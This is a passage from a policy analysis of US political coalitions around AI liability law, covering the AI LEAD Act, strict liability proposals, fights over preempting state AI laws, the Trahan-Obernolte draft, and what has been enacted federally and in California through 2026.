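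Hawley has moved away from the idea that lawsuits could replace an agency. The week he introduced the AI LEAD Act, he and Blumenthal also proposed that developers of advanced models submit them to the Energy Department for testing and approval before deployment (Reason, 2025). He and Murphy later proposed making companies liable for hacking by AI agents. These positions put him at odds with much of his party. At his September hearing, Republicans Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed competition with China, while Democrats called for mandatory safety standards.

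Trump has been less consistent than Bessent. He wrote in September that the government already had "tremendous" power over AI companies, and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He then had AI executives sign safety commitments that he called "morally binding", which suggests nobody could sue to enforce them.

Many people who want new laws support letting private individuals sue. The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill would also stop developers from forcing victims into private arbitration. Tort-reform groups are more wary. One of ALEC's other model laws would stop courts from letting people sue under a safety statute unless legislators had expressly allowed it.

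Damage caps have not yet divided the coalition, perhaps because no bill has advanced far enough for anyone to bargain over them. The sponsors' summaries of the AI LEAD Act and the Institute's bill mention no cap on what victims can recover. Open-weight models could be more divisive, because Republicans who want American models to compete with China's might see the Institute's five-year rule for open releases as helping Chinese developers.

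There is little good polling on liability itself. A poll could easily find that most voters want AI companies to pay for the harm they cause, but Sacks and the Future of Life Institute would both agree with that. Pollsters would learn more by asking whether a company should pay even if it took every known precaution, or if a criminal misused its model.

### The fights over state laws

The coalition has been most successful at stopping Congress from overriding state AI laws. Blackburn led the effort to remove a moratorium on state AI rules, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1 in July 2025. Eight months later, her draft bill combined new negligence and strict liability claims with preemption of some state laws. She was apparently willing to give up some state rules if Congress replaced them. The vote is good evidence that senators opposed a moratorium with no federal replacement, but it reveals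 little about their views on liability.

Republican lawmakers tried again that November to preempt state enforcement of AI laws (Quinlan, 2025), but Congress did not pass their language. On 11 December Trump signed an order telling the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Leake & Andersson note that the order said it was not meant to preempt child safety laws, but did not address liability for AI products. Child protection seems to have had more political force than liability in general.

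The June 2026 draft bill from Trahan, a Democrat, and Obernolte, a Republican, split the coalition differently. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) collects the reactions. Chip Roy, a very conservative Republican, called preemption a "non-starter". The presidents of a teachers' union and a flight attendants' union gave the bill a "hard no", and the Tech Oversight Project complained that it would replace "a state floor with a federal ceiling". The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, liked the bill's outside audits but wanted states to keep leading. NetChoice, which represents technology companies, disliked the audits because they might expose trade secrets.

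Roy and the unions could work together to block the bill without agreeing on what should replace it. They were mostly defending state regulation, since the draft would not have affected ordinary tort claims. Trahan took positions from both sides of the usual divide, as she was willing to override some state laws in June and then in October proposed the federal bill closest to Weil's version of strict liability.

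### What has become law

Congress had passed none of the federal liability proposals by early December 2026. In February, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025. The act covers intimate images published without consent, including deepfakes, and does not make frontier developers pay for harm their models cause.

California has gone further. Besides the 2025 law that stops defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy, the state enacted SB 243 that October, letting people injured by certain chatbots sue. The website Humanoid Liability calls it the first state AI law to give victims that right. But Democrats control California's legislature and did not need Republican votes, so these laws are weak evidence that the national coalition can pass anything.

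Democrats' gains in the November midterms may make a federal standard more likely, although *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) predicts that states will keep passing different laws. A federal bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Its sponsors would also have to decide whether states could keep adding their own liability laws.
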